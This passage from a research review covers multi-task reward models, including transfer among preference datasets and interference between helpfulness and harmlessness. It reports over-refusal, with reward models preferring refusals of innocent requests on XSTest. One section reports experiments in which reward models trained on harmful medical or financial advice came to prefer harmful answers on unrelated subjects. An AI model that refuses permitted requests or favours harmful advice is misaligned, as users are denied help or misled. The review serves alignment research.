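Each row of Xᵢ describes one example by *d* features. The matrix B, which all tasks share, reduces those features to *r* numbers, where *r* is the shared capacity. Aᵢ contains task *i*'s own weights for those *r* numbers.

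If *r* is at least the number of tasks, B can store each task's best solution separately, so the tasks neither interfere with nor help each other. If *r* is 1, all the tasks have to use the same direction in feature space, and each can only scale it or reverse its sign. This sharing can harm a task, but it can also help one that has too little data to find a good direction by itself. For a domain with few preference pairs, such as video generation, greater capacity can therefore reduce both interference from other domains and the benefit of sharing with them.

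Tasks need similar solutions to share a model of limited capacity well, but similar solutions aren't enough. In one simulation, Wu, Zhang and Ré gave the source and target tasks solutions with a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The source task helped the target task when its inputs varied along the same directions as the target's, but when they varied along other directions, it hurt the target task until the source had many more examples.

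The same thing can happen in a simple reward model. Suppose responses differ in correctness and friendliness, and the target domain's annotators care only about correctness, so the right weights are 1 and 0. The source domain's annotators use weights of 1 and 0.6. Both domains supply the same number of examples, and the model fits one pair of weights to all of them by minimizing squared error. In the target data, correctness and friendliness are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

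| Source variance in correctness | Source variance in friendliness | Shared weight on friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 + 1) = 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (10 × 0.6) / (10 + 1) = 0.55 |

The annotators' standards are identical in both rows, but the reward model learns a strong, unwanted preference for friendliness in the target domain when the source responses differ mainly in friendliness, and almost none when they differ mainly in correctness. Comparing only what two groups of annotators value would miss this difference.

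This example leaves out the task-specific weights Aᵢ because an ordinary reward model has none. In the model of Wu, Zhang and Ré, two tasks with exactly opposite solutions are compatible because one task's weight can reverse the sign of the shared direction. A reward model with one scalar head cannot reverse the sign for just one domain, so opposite solutions in two value domains become a label conflict.

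The vision experiments have the same limitation. Each task has its own output layers, and an image has both a depth map and a set of edges, so a model can predict both correctly. Negative affinity between these tasks points to a problem with capacity, data or optimization. Between helpfulness and harmlessness, it could also come from contradictory labels, and the affinity score alone would not show the cause. Repeating the measurement with models of several sizes would help, because a label conflict should persist however large the model gets.

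### Affinity methods for language models

More recent work has reduced the computation needed to estimate affinity for large language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, first showed why affinity matters by training Llama models on ten language tasks, singly and in pairs. With full fine-tuning, training on a pair did worse than training on single tasks for 20 of the 45 pairs. This rose to 27 pairs with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it, and to 33 with QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights to four bits.

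This fits the argument about capacity, although compression itself may do some damage. It matters for reward models because researchers often train them with LoRA, and any negative transfer they find might shrink or disappear with full fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues estimate the affinity between two datasets by averaging the performance on one of them over many random groups that contain both. Training a model on every group would take too much computation, but the LoRA weights stay close enough to their starting point for a linear approximation to work. They compute the gradients once and use them to predict the result for each group, with an error below 5% and about 105 times less computation.

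*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) measures affinities among 309 instruction-following tasks by training one model per task. For each pair of tasks, it compares the probability each model gives to the other task's correct answers with the probability that task's own model gives them. This avoids training a model on each of the 47,586 pairs. However, the score averages the two directions, so it cannot show when only one task harms the other. It also measures how well single-task models do on each other's data rather than what happens when the tasks are trained together.

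*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) deals with that problem by training jointly on a small number of task groups. It first estimates affinity from the similarity of the tasks' parameter updates, then uses the measured gains to train a predictor that corrects those estimates. *ChemOPD* (2026) groups chemistry tasks into specialists with a simpler measure, the cosine between one task's training gradient and another's validation gradient. It uses the cosine so that tasks with large gradients don't dominate the grouping.

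Gradient-based estimates of task affinity may work poorly when tasks share few examples. For chemistry, *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) recommends that two tasks share at least 40% of their compounds, and reports that below 30% the results are indistinguishable from noise. The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data contain mostly different prompts, so they probably overlap too little to meet this recommendation. The threshold may differ for language, but a team should check any gradient-based estimate of affinity between preference domains against a few joint training runs.

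### Transfer among six preference datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) contains the closest thing to an affinity matrix for reward models. It studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

They used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness data, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic's harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the true labels for half the training data. This teacher labelled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned from its labels. For comparison, they trained another 8-billion-parameter model on true labels. They tested every model on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category,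 then repeated the experiment with Qwen models.

The models trained on true labels show how well preferences transfer without errors from the teacher. These results are for Llama, averaged over three seeds.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset in the category |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 71.3% (UltraFeedback), 67.8% (Anthropic) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 73.5% (HelpSteer3), 71.5% (Anthropic) |
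| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.6% | 64.7% (UltraFeedback), 61.0% (HelpSteer3) |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5% | 70.2% (RAIL), 64.9% (PKU-SafeRLHF) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 96.5% (RAIL), 92.6% (Anthropic) |
| RAIL | 91.1% | 90.2% (Anthropic), 81.2% (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

Datasets that share a label such as "helpfulness" don't necessarily reflect the same standard. Across both model families, switching to another helpfulness dataset lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points. The datasets differ in much more than their annotators' values, though. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens and Anthropic's average 56. People labelled both of those datasets, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback.

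For harmlessness, the average drop was only 2.0 points, mainly because of PKU-SafeRLHF. In both model families, models trained on RAIL or Anthropic's data scored higher on its test pairs than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though RAIL had the smallest training set of the six. Transfer in the other direction was poor, and the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 7.7 points below the specialist on Anthropic's harmlessness data. These results support adding RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF much more than adding PKU-SafeRLHF to Anthropic's data.

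All six Llama students trained on their teachers' labels beat those teachers in their own domains, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. They also matched or beat their teachers on other datasets, by up to 5.8 points. However, a teacher is a weak baseline on a dataset it has never trained on. The student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 54.4% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, which is barely better than guessing and only 1.5 points above its teacher.

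Averaged over both families, the students scored 1.0 point below specialists (models trained on true labels from the dataset being tested) in their own domain, and 6.4 points below them on other datasets. Models trained on true labels from a different dataset were already 5.2 points below the specialists, so only about 1.2 points of the students' 6.4-point shortfall came from the teacher's errors.

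Le and colleagues suspected that training was replacing general features with features specific to one dataset. They added a penalty for moving the model's final-layer activations away from those of a frozen copy of the original model:

L = L(preferences) + λ · (average squared distance between the activations)

With the penalty weight λ at 0.0001, the shortfall on other datasets fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and in their own domains the students slightly outperformed models trained on true labels. Larger penalties generally did worse, probably because the model could not adapt enough. The improvement supports the idea that the original model's features are useful across preference datasets. Those features have limits, though, since a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty was still 2.6 points worse than its own teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

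These results are not a true affinity matrix, because no model was trained on two datasets together. In the vision experiments, transfer of this kind did not predict the results of joint training at all. Le and colleagues also did not test a helpfulness model on harmlessness data, where models trained only on helpfulness are known to fail. Their matrix therefore covers disagreement within each value but not conflict between the two.

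### Learning preferences that ignore the domain

If preferences in different domains have something in common, a reward model might transfer better if it could not tell the domains apart. DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025) introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tries to achieve this when only the source domain has preference labels. The target domain supplies prompts and responses without any labels. The model has a reward head and a second head called a critic, and training repeats three steps:

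1. The critic learns to give higher scores to source examples than to target examples. A penalty limits how quickly its score can change, so the difference between the average scores approximates the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move one set of points onto the other.
2. The language model changes its internal vectors to make this difference smaller.
3. The reward head and the language model train on the labelled source pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

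The method rests on a bound on the reward model's error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and K limits how quickly the reward can change between points. If the model ranks source pairs accurately and the domains are close, it must also rank target pairs accurately.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter model in four kinds of transfer. The first three rows of the table give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

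| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal text to ordinary internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to full student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as training on labels in the target language. For essays, it closed little of the gap, and a simpler method that also trained the model to generate the preferred source responses reached the same correlation.

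The bound assumes that the same true reward function applies to both domains and that only the prompts and responses differ. This is reasonable when the target data is a translation of the source data. It does not hold for helpfulness and harmlessness, because annotators judge them by different standards, so a low source error and a small distance between the domains do not guarantee a low error on the target.

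Making those two domains indistinguishable could even do harm, because DIAL would push the reward model to discard much of the information about whether a request is dangerous. If the labelled data covered only helpfulness, the model could treat an answer to a dangerous request like an answer to an ordinary one and score it highly.

Wu and Choudhury give an example of a similar failure, in which a model must pick the odd one out from a set of foods. In the source data it is always a vegetable among fruits, while in the target data it is a fruit among vegetables. The model can make the two domains' internal vectors similar and still learn the rule "not fruit", which picks the right item in every source example but favours the ordinary items, the vegetables, in the target. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, which may rule out such shortcuts but cannot supply a standard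 that the source labels never contained.

### How errors spread between domains

Shared features can also carry a bad preference from one domain to another. Earlier research found that language models trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for this effect in reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They trained two strong 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork series, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, to prefer harmful advice on one subject, then tested them on others.

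Puri and Prakash used a language model to write 1,000 medical and 1,000 financial questions, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one. In one question, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor should see the child that day, while the harmful one is that there is usually no need to hurry. They labelled the harmful answers as preferred and trained each reward model on one subject for a single pass, using LoRA. The two answers to each question were similar in length and how often they hedged, so that the models could not rely on those cues.

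For testing, they had a different language model write 799 pairs across eight subjects. Before the training, both reward models preferred the sound answer in every pair. The table shows how often the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer afterwards.

| Subject of the test question | After harmful medical training | After harmful financial training | After politeness training |
|---|---|---|---|
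| Medical | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Financial | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Home and DIY safety | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Legal | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Sports | 95% | 98% | 10% |
| Career | 86% | 98% | 9% |
| Technology and security | 86% | 98% | 6% |
| Relationships | 55% | 90% | 2% |

Across the seven subjects not included in training, the average was 86.0% after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The Qwen-based model gave similar averages of about 90% and 95%. Results varied by subject, with medical training reversing almost every judgment about home safety but only about half of those about relationships.

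Overall scores on a standard benchmark would have shown little sign of the problem. The Llama-based model's score on *RewardBench 2* fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and to 79.0% after financial training, but both scores were still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9%. Safety accuracy fell further, by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but stayed above 85%. A developer using overall scores to choose between either trained model and the Qwen-based one would have picked the trained model, which usually prefers harmful advice.

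The high safety scores also show that the models had not learned to prefer every kind of harm. Puri and Prakash tested them on eight open-ended questions from the earlier research on language models, on topics such as marital problems and what the model would do as ruler of the world. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of answer pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. A preference for plausible bad advice spread most easily, and the rates were highest for questions that resembled requests for advice. After medical training, the model chose the harmful answer in 69% of pairs about a husband but in none about historical figures.

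The politeness column in the table is a control. Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. After this training, the model preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5% of the test pairs, which suggests that narrow training alone isn't enough to reverse its judgment of harm.

That is still well above zero, and the control has flaws that may explain it. The politer answers were 29% longer and often less specific, and they hedged more. The harmful answers in the test set also hedged more than the sound ones, so the model may have learned to prefer hedging. When Puri and Prakash trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the control's rate rose to 19.4%, compared with 92.6% after harmful medical training.

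Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same harmful pairs. One method, supervised fine-tuning, taught the models to reproduce the harmful answers. The other, direct preference optimization, used both answers in each pair. The language models don't output a score, so Puri and Prakash counted how often the models gave the harmful answer a higher average probability per token than the other answer.

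| Model and training subject | Language model before | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

The reward models changed much more, although they had started with no preference for harmful answers. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because probability per token also reflects how natural a sentence sounds, while a reward model's score is a direct judgment of the response. Still, the result gives no reason to think that reward models resist this kind of damage better than the models they supervise.

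### Two changes at the scored token

Puri and Prakash then looked for the cause inside the reward models. A scalar reward model computes its score from the internal vector *h* at the last token, which they call the scored token:

r = w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α

Here *w* is the scalar head's vector of weights, and α is the angle between *w* and *h*. The score is positive when α is below 90° and negative when it is above. The lengths of the vectors barely changed in the Llama-based model, so nearly all of the change in its scores came from the angles.

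| Llama-based reward model | Average angle, sound answers | Average angle, harmful answers | Average score gap in favour of the sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| After politeness training | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| After harmful medical training | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| After harmful financial training | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

One change is compression, meaning that the vectors for the sound and harmful answers to a question move closer together. They were about 28° apart before training and about 4° apart after either harmful training or politeness training, and the score gaps shrank with the angle. Because both kinds of training had this effect, it seems to result from narrow training in general. Accuracy doesn't reflect the compression because it ignores the size of the score gaps.

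The other change was a small rotation that occurred only with the harmful data. It left the vectors for harmful answers 1.0° to 1.4° closer to the scalar head than those for sound answers. This was enough to reverse the rankings because compression had already brought the two groups close together. The scalar head turned by less than half a degree. Training had changed the features that the head uses for every subject, which helps to explain why medical training affected judgments about law and sport.

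Compression came before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, it had removed 70% of the difference between the two groups' angles to the scalar head in the Llama-based model, but the model still preferred the harmful answer in no more than 8.1% of pairs. This order doesn't prove that the reversal needs compression. The language models trained with direct preference optimization also moved towards harmful answers, even though their internal vectors for the two kinds of answer moved further apart. Puri and Prakash suggest testing whether compression is necessary by training a reward model on harmful pairs while forcing it to keep its original score gaps.

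Shared structure transfers errors as readily as good judgment. The features that let a reward model apply what it has learned about medicine to legal questions can also carry over its mistakes about medicine. High affinity between two domains is useful only if the labels in both are sound, and a team that pools data from many sources can't assume that bad labels in one domain will affect only the model's judgments in that domain.

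However, this experiment trained the models in sequence, so it doesn't show how far an error would spread in joint training. The 1,000 harmful pairs included nothing to counteract the change in the other seven subjects. In joint training, correctly labelled legal pairs would counteract a drift towards bad legal advice. Because the prompt reveals the subject, a large enough model could learn to prefer harmful answers only for medical questions. Mixing the harmful medical pairs with sound pairs from the other subjects would test whether it does, and varying the number of sound pairs would show how many are needed to stop the error from spreading.

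## Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Bai and colleagues (2022) and Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) ran the two main experiments on training one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the same source of data but disagree about how much the two values interfere. Model size and the way the later study counts a loss each explain part of the disagreement.

### Anthropic's mixing experiments

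Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At each size they varied the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total at 42,000. They then measured accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

Models trained on only one value scored far below chance on the other, so they had learned to put the other value's pairs in the wrong order. A model trained only on helpfulness presumably gives the higher score to the response that does more of what the user asked, and in a conversation about robbing a bank that is usually the more harmful response. The below-chance scores are strong evidence that the two halves of the data reward opposite behaviour, but not that joint training must fail.

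The mixtures did much better. For large models, the average of the two accuracies rose steeply once the data contained some of each value and then stayed nearly flat, so the exact proportions mattered little. For small models, the average changed more gradually and had a clearer peak in the middle.

Since the total was fixed, every harmlessness comparison replaced a helpfulness comparison, and some loss of helpfulness accuracy was likely even without interference. A formula that the paper fits to models trained on helpfulness alone gives an idea of how much:

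accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, halving the data lowers the score by 0.015 × 0.69, or about 1 percentage point. A model trained on a half-and-half mixture should therefore score about a point lower on helpfulness than the helpfulness-only model just because it has half as much helpfulness data.

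In a second experiment, the researchers changed how much each value counted in the loss:

L = L(helpfulness) + λ · L(harmlessness)

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. An appendix caption gives the same figures as increases in the error rate, but on either reading the smallest model lost about five times as much as the largest. The average of helpfulness and harmlessness accuracy was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1, probably because the dataset has fewer harmlessness comparisons.

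The small drop in accuracy at 52 billion parameters also suggests that few labels in this data truly conflict. If two inputs had opposite labels and the model could not tell them apart, multiplying one side's weight by ten would usually reverse the model's choice. Helpfulness accuracy would then have fallen at every model size.

Bai and colleagues also added summarization to the training data by rewriting an existing set of human comparisons between summaries as conversations in which a user asks for a summary. Large reward models trained on this data together with the helpfulness and harmlessness data did as well on each of the two datasets as models trained on that dataset alone. The summary data came from a different team and different annotators, so adding a new source of data did not by itself cause interference.

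Reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, so they were right more often than their score gaps implied. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models also had smaller score gaps than the specialist models. If under-confidence explains this too, some of those gaps were too small for how often the mixed models were right.

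### Classifying the request first

To explain why large models handled the two objectives better, Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model may first classify the request and then score the response by the standard for that class. In the earlier example of compliance and refusal, the interaction term serves the same purpose. A model that classifies requests well can apply both standards with little interference, and larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

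In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers recorded a model's internal vectors for many helpfulness prompts and measured how far a new prompt's vector lay from them. If harmful prompts lie further away, this distance can identify them without training on harmful examples. The researchers scored the method by the chance that a random harmful prompt lies further away than a random helpfulness prompt, which is 50% for a useless measure. The chance was about 85% in the largest model and lower in smaller ones, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

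Adding ten harmful examples raised the figure to 94% for the largest model and 86% for the smallest, which has 13 million parameters. So even the smallest model's internal vectors contained a lot of information about which kind of request it had received. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness sees thousands of harmful prompts, so a small one may be worse at adjusting how it scores responses to those prompts than at recognising them.

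However, separating these two sets of prompts is easier than judging harm, because crowdworkers wrote one of them to make a model misbehave. A classifier can do well at this by reacting to alarming words, but it would then misjudge an innocent question about how to kill a computer process.

### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova started with six language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the newer SmolLM2 family. From each, they trained separate reward models on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data, the harmlessness half, and both, with three random seeds for each, for a total of 54 reward models. They tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from *RewardBench*, *RewardBench 2* and *RM-Bench*.

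In validation on Anthropic's data, the mixed models scored 1 to 6 points below the average of the two specialists built from the same language model, which supports the conclusion that the two values interfere. The results on the public benchmarks are harder to interpret, because a specialist can score very well on those benchmarks without being able to recognise a harmful request.

XSTest, a set of questions included in *RewardBench*, tests whether a reward model prefers refusals only when a request is harmful. Lambert and colleagues selected 154 pairs in which the request is harmful and the preferred response is a refusal, and 250 pairs in which an innocent request sounds dangerous and the preferred response answers it. Where none of their language models refused, they used a fixed apology as the refusal. A reward model that always prefers refusals gets 100% on the first group and 0% on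 the second, for an average of 50%. A model that never prefers refusals also averages 50%. *RM-Bench* divides its safety questions in the same way.

The next table uses the accuracies that Tanwar and Atanasova published for each task, averaged over all six language models. The two columns of averages are calculated from these accuracies and weight both groups equally.

| Training data | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | XSTest average | *RM-Bench* safety average |
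|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 70.9% |

For both kinds of request, the harmlessness specialist almost always rates a refusal higher, and the helpfulness specialist almost never does. Only the mixed model's ratings depend on the kind of request. It scores lower than the better specialist in each group, but that specialist scores well because it favors the same type of response regardless of the request.

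Which model is most accurate overall depends on the proportion of requests that are harmful. At the XSTest accuracies, the harmlessness specialist beats the mixed model only if more than 82% of requests should be refused, and the helpfulness specialist beats it only if fewer than 27% should be. Most chatbot users ask for nothing harmful, so the proportion could easily be below 27%. A developer might still choose the mixed model, because overall accuracy gives an unnecessary refusal the same weight as help with a serious crime.

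Of the eight harmlessness tasks, five always favour a refusal and only two always favour an answer. The harmlessness specialists average 70.8% across the eight and the mixed models 60.6%, but much of that lead comes from favouring refusals regardless of the prompt.

Some of the gap between the mixed models and the harmlessness specialists can't be dismissed. On a *RewardBench* task of dangerous requests, the mixed models scored the refusal higher in only 41.6% of pairs, against 95.8% for the specialists. On a similar task called Do Not Answer, the figures were 31.2% and 88.7%. The specialists' scores don't show that they can identify dangerous requests, but the mixed models clearly failed to identify many of them. A policy trained on such a mixed model would often receive a higher reward for complying with a dangerous request than for refusing it.

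The 17 helpfulness tasks show little sign of interference. The helpfulness specialists average 51.3% and the mixed models 50.3%. The mixed models score 7 points lower on the easy part of MT-Bench, which has only 28 pairs, and 7 points higher on a mathematics task with 447. Both averages are low because several of the tasks have four candidate answers or deliberately misleading ones.

### What behavioural retention measures

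Tanwar and Atanasova base part of their case on behavioural retention. If C_H, C_S and C_HS are the sets of test cases that the helpfulness specialist, the harmlessness specialist and the mixed model get right, then:

retention = |C_HS ∩ (C_H ∪ C_S)| / |C_H ∪ C_S|

The denominator of the retention score counts every case that at least one specialist gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks, which the paper describes as low.

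When the specialists prefer opposite responses on every pair, one of them is always right, so the denominator includes the whole test set and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. This nearly happened on the harmlessness tasks, so retention adds almost nothing to the accuracy figures there. On the XSTest requests that should be refused, retention was 86.4% and the mixed models' accuracy was 86.1%. Across all eight tasks, retention was 62% and accuracy was 61%.

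In effect, the measure compares the mixed model with an imaginary judge who always knows which specialist to trust. A developer who had both specialists and could choose between them for each request would still do worse than that judge. Retention can also be low when nothing has gone wrong. If three models are each right on 70% of pairs and make independent errors, the third has a retention of 70% relative to the other two.

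Three of the four lowest values, all between about 0.24 and 0.26, come from adversarial tasks in LLMBar, an instruction-following test in which the wrong response looks attractive but doesn't do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova found that the harmlessness specialists did better than the helpfulness specialists on these tasks, and concluded that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive answers.

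| LLMBar task | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar instruction | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| Instruction altered by GPT-4 | 64.7% | 22.8% | 22.3% |
| Written by hand | 65.5% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Unhelpful output from GPT-4 | 63.7% | 40.7% | 43.4% |

Another explanation is that the harmlessness specialists tend to prefer whichever response looks less helpful. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, which pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, they picked the better answer only 17.8% of the time. This preference would also produce high scores on a test where the more attractive answers are wrong. The mixed models do about as well on these tasks as the helpfulness specialists. Their retention is low because the measure also penalizes them for failing to match correct choices that the harmlessness specialists may have made for a bad reason.

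### Shared neurons

To find the cause of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at neurons, the units in a model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron outputs a number called its activation. For every specialist, they averaged each neuron's activation over that specialist's data and treated the top 10% of neurons as important.

The researchers found that the two specialists' important neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 10% of the neurons would overlap by only about 5%. But the important neurons are concentrated in the late layers, and random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%.

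Even 30% may be too low a baseline, because both specialists start from the same language model, and a neuron that was very active before reward training may well stay that way whatever the training data. Comparing two helpfulness specialists trained with different seeds, or one specialist with the original language model, would show how much of the overlap comes from their shared starting model.

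The researchers then ablated the important neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness specialists, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness specialists, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that neurons that support one value suppress the other.

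The same pattern would appear if ablation just made the models' choices more random. On XSTest, the harmlessness specialists' accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on prompts that should be refused, and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on prompts that should be answered. Both figures moved towards 50%, and their average stayed at 52%. A model that is almost always wrong will score higher when its choices become more random, without getting any better at judging the other value.

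Ablating the mixed models is more informative because they had some ability that ablation could reduce. The researchers separately removed the neurons important to both specialists, those important only to the harmlessness specialist, and those important only to the helpfulness specialist.

| Neurons removed from the mixed model | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks | XSTest average afterwards |
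|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.8% |
| Important to both specialists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points | 59.2% |
| Important for harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points | 75.4% |
| Important for helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points | 73.6% |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, although an overlap of 50% makes that group about twice as large as either of the others. Tanwar and Atanasova regard them as the place where the two values conflict. The last column, calculated from their results for each task, suggests that these neurons may also resolve the interference they cause. Removing them took away most of the mixed models' ability to tell harmful requests from innocent ones, while removing either of the other groups had little effect.

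The paper's most direct evidence of conflict comes from activation patching. The researchers replaced the shared neurons' activations in a mixed model with those from the helpfulness specialist and, separately, with those from the harmlessness specialist. They scored a task as +1 if the two replacements changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, which is too close to zero to mean much.

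The result on harmlessness tasks is good evidence that the shared neurons carry the specialists' opposite preferences, but it doesn't show whether they also lower the mixed model's accuracy. The score for compliance and refusal discussed earlier ranks every pair correctly, even though a helpfulness specialist would give compliance a positive weight and a harmlessness specialist a negative one. Copying in one specialist's weight would therefore push the combined score in the opposite direction from copying in the other's. To test whether the shared neurons reduce accuracy, researchers could train mixed models that keep the two values' neurons apart and check whether accuracy improves.

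### How much model size explains

Tanwar and Atanasova trained every parameter of their models to make the models easier to interpret, and they had only enough computing power for small ones. But their results for individual models allow a rough test of the effect of model size. In the next table, the shortfall is the difference between a mixed model's validation accuracy and the average accuracy of its two specialists, with each specialist measured on its own data. The other columns give the mixed model's accuracy on dangerous requests and its average accuracy on the two XSTest groups.

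| Language model | Shortfall in validation accuracy | Dangerous requests | XSTest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 6.1 points | 15.3% | 67.9% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 4.0 points | 35.7% | 78.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 1.0 point | 69.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.8 points | 37.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.5 points | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.9 points | 44.3% | 73.9% |

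In the SmolLM2 family, every measure improves with size. The smallest mixed model nearly always scores compliance with a dangerous request above refusal, while the largest scores refusal higher in more than two-thirds of cases and nearly matches its specialists on validation data. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend. GPT-2 Large does worse than GPT-2 Medium on all three measures, though its validation results varied widely between seeds. More parameters seem to help only if training uses them well.

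Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. In their experiments, policies with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some general ability when trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger ones did not. All 54 models in the later study are well below 10 billion parameters. The results of Zeng and colleagues fit this trend, since their mixed model trailed the specialists by less at 7 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion.

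Larger reward models may also depend less on safety data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained models of several sizes on one preference dataset at a time. Models trained on the SafeRLHF safety dataset did best on the safety part of *RewardBench*, but their advantage over models trained on other data was larger at 350 million and 1 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Larger language models may have learned more about which requests are dangerous before reward training begins.

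Public reward models are a much weaker test because each comes from a different team with its own data, but some are far larger. Liu and colleagues tested several on *RM-Bench* in 2024. The averages in the last column are calculated from their two safety groups.

| Reward model | Parameters | Should refuse | Should respond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 93.1% | 54.5% | 73.8% |
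| Eurus-RM | 7 billion | 85.6% | 56.9% | 71.2% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 77.6% | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| InternLM2-Reward | 20 billion | 75.5% | 56.7% | 66.1% |
| InternLM2-Reward | 7 billion | 74.5% | 49.7% | 62.1% |

All the models did better when a refusal was right than on innocent questions, where none scored far above the 50% expected by chance. The largest model leaned towards refusal less than the others but had a lower average score than two models about forty times smaller. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model did better on both kinds of question.

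*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 scalar reward models and judges on real users' requests, using GPT-4's scores to decide which response was better. Unlike most safety tests, it also compares two harmless responses to see whether a model can pick the better one. The table gives the accuracy on pairs for three model families, each tested at two sizes.

| Family | Helpfulness, smaller to larger | Harmlessness, smaller to larger |
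|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 as a judge, 8 and 70 billion | 67.5% to 81.1% | 65.3% to 73.9% |
| Skywork critic, 8 and 70 billion | 72.5% to 75.3% | 57.8% to 61.4% |
| InternLM2-Reward, 7 and 20 billion | 78.2% to 76.3% | 71.2% to 67.0% |

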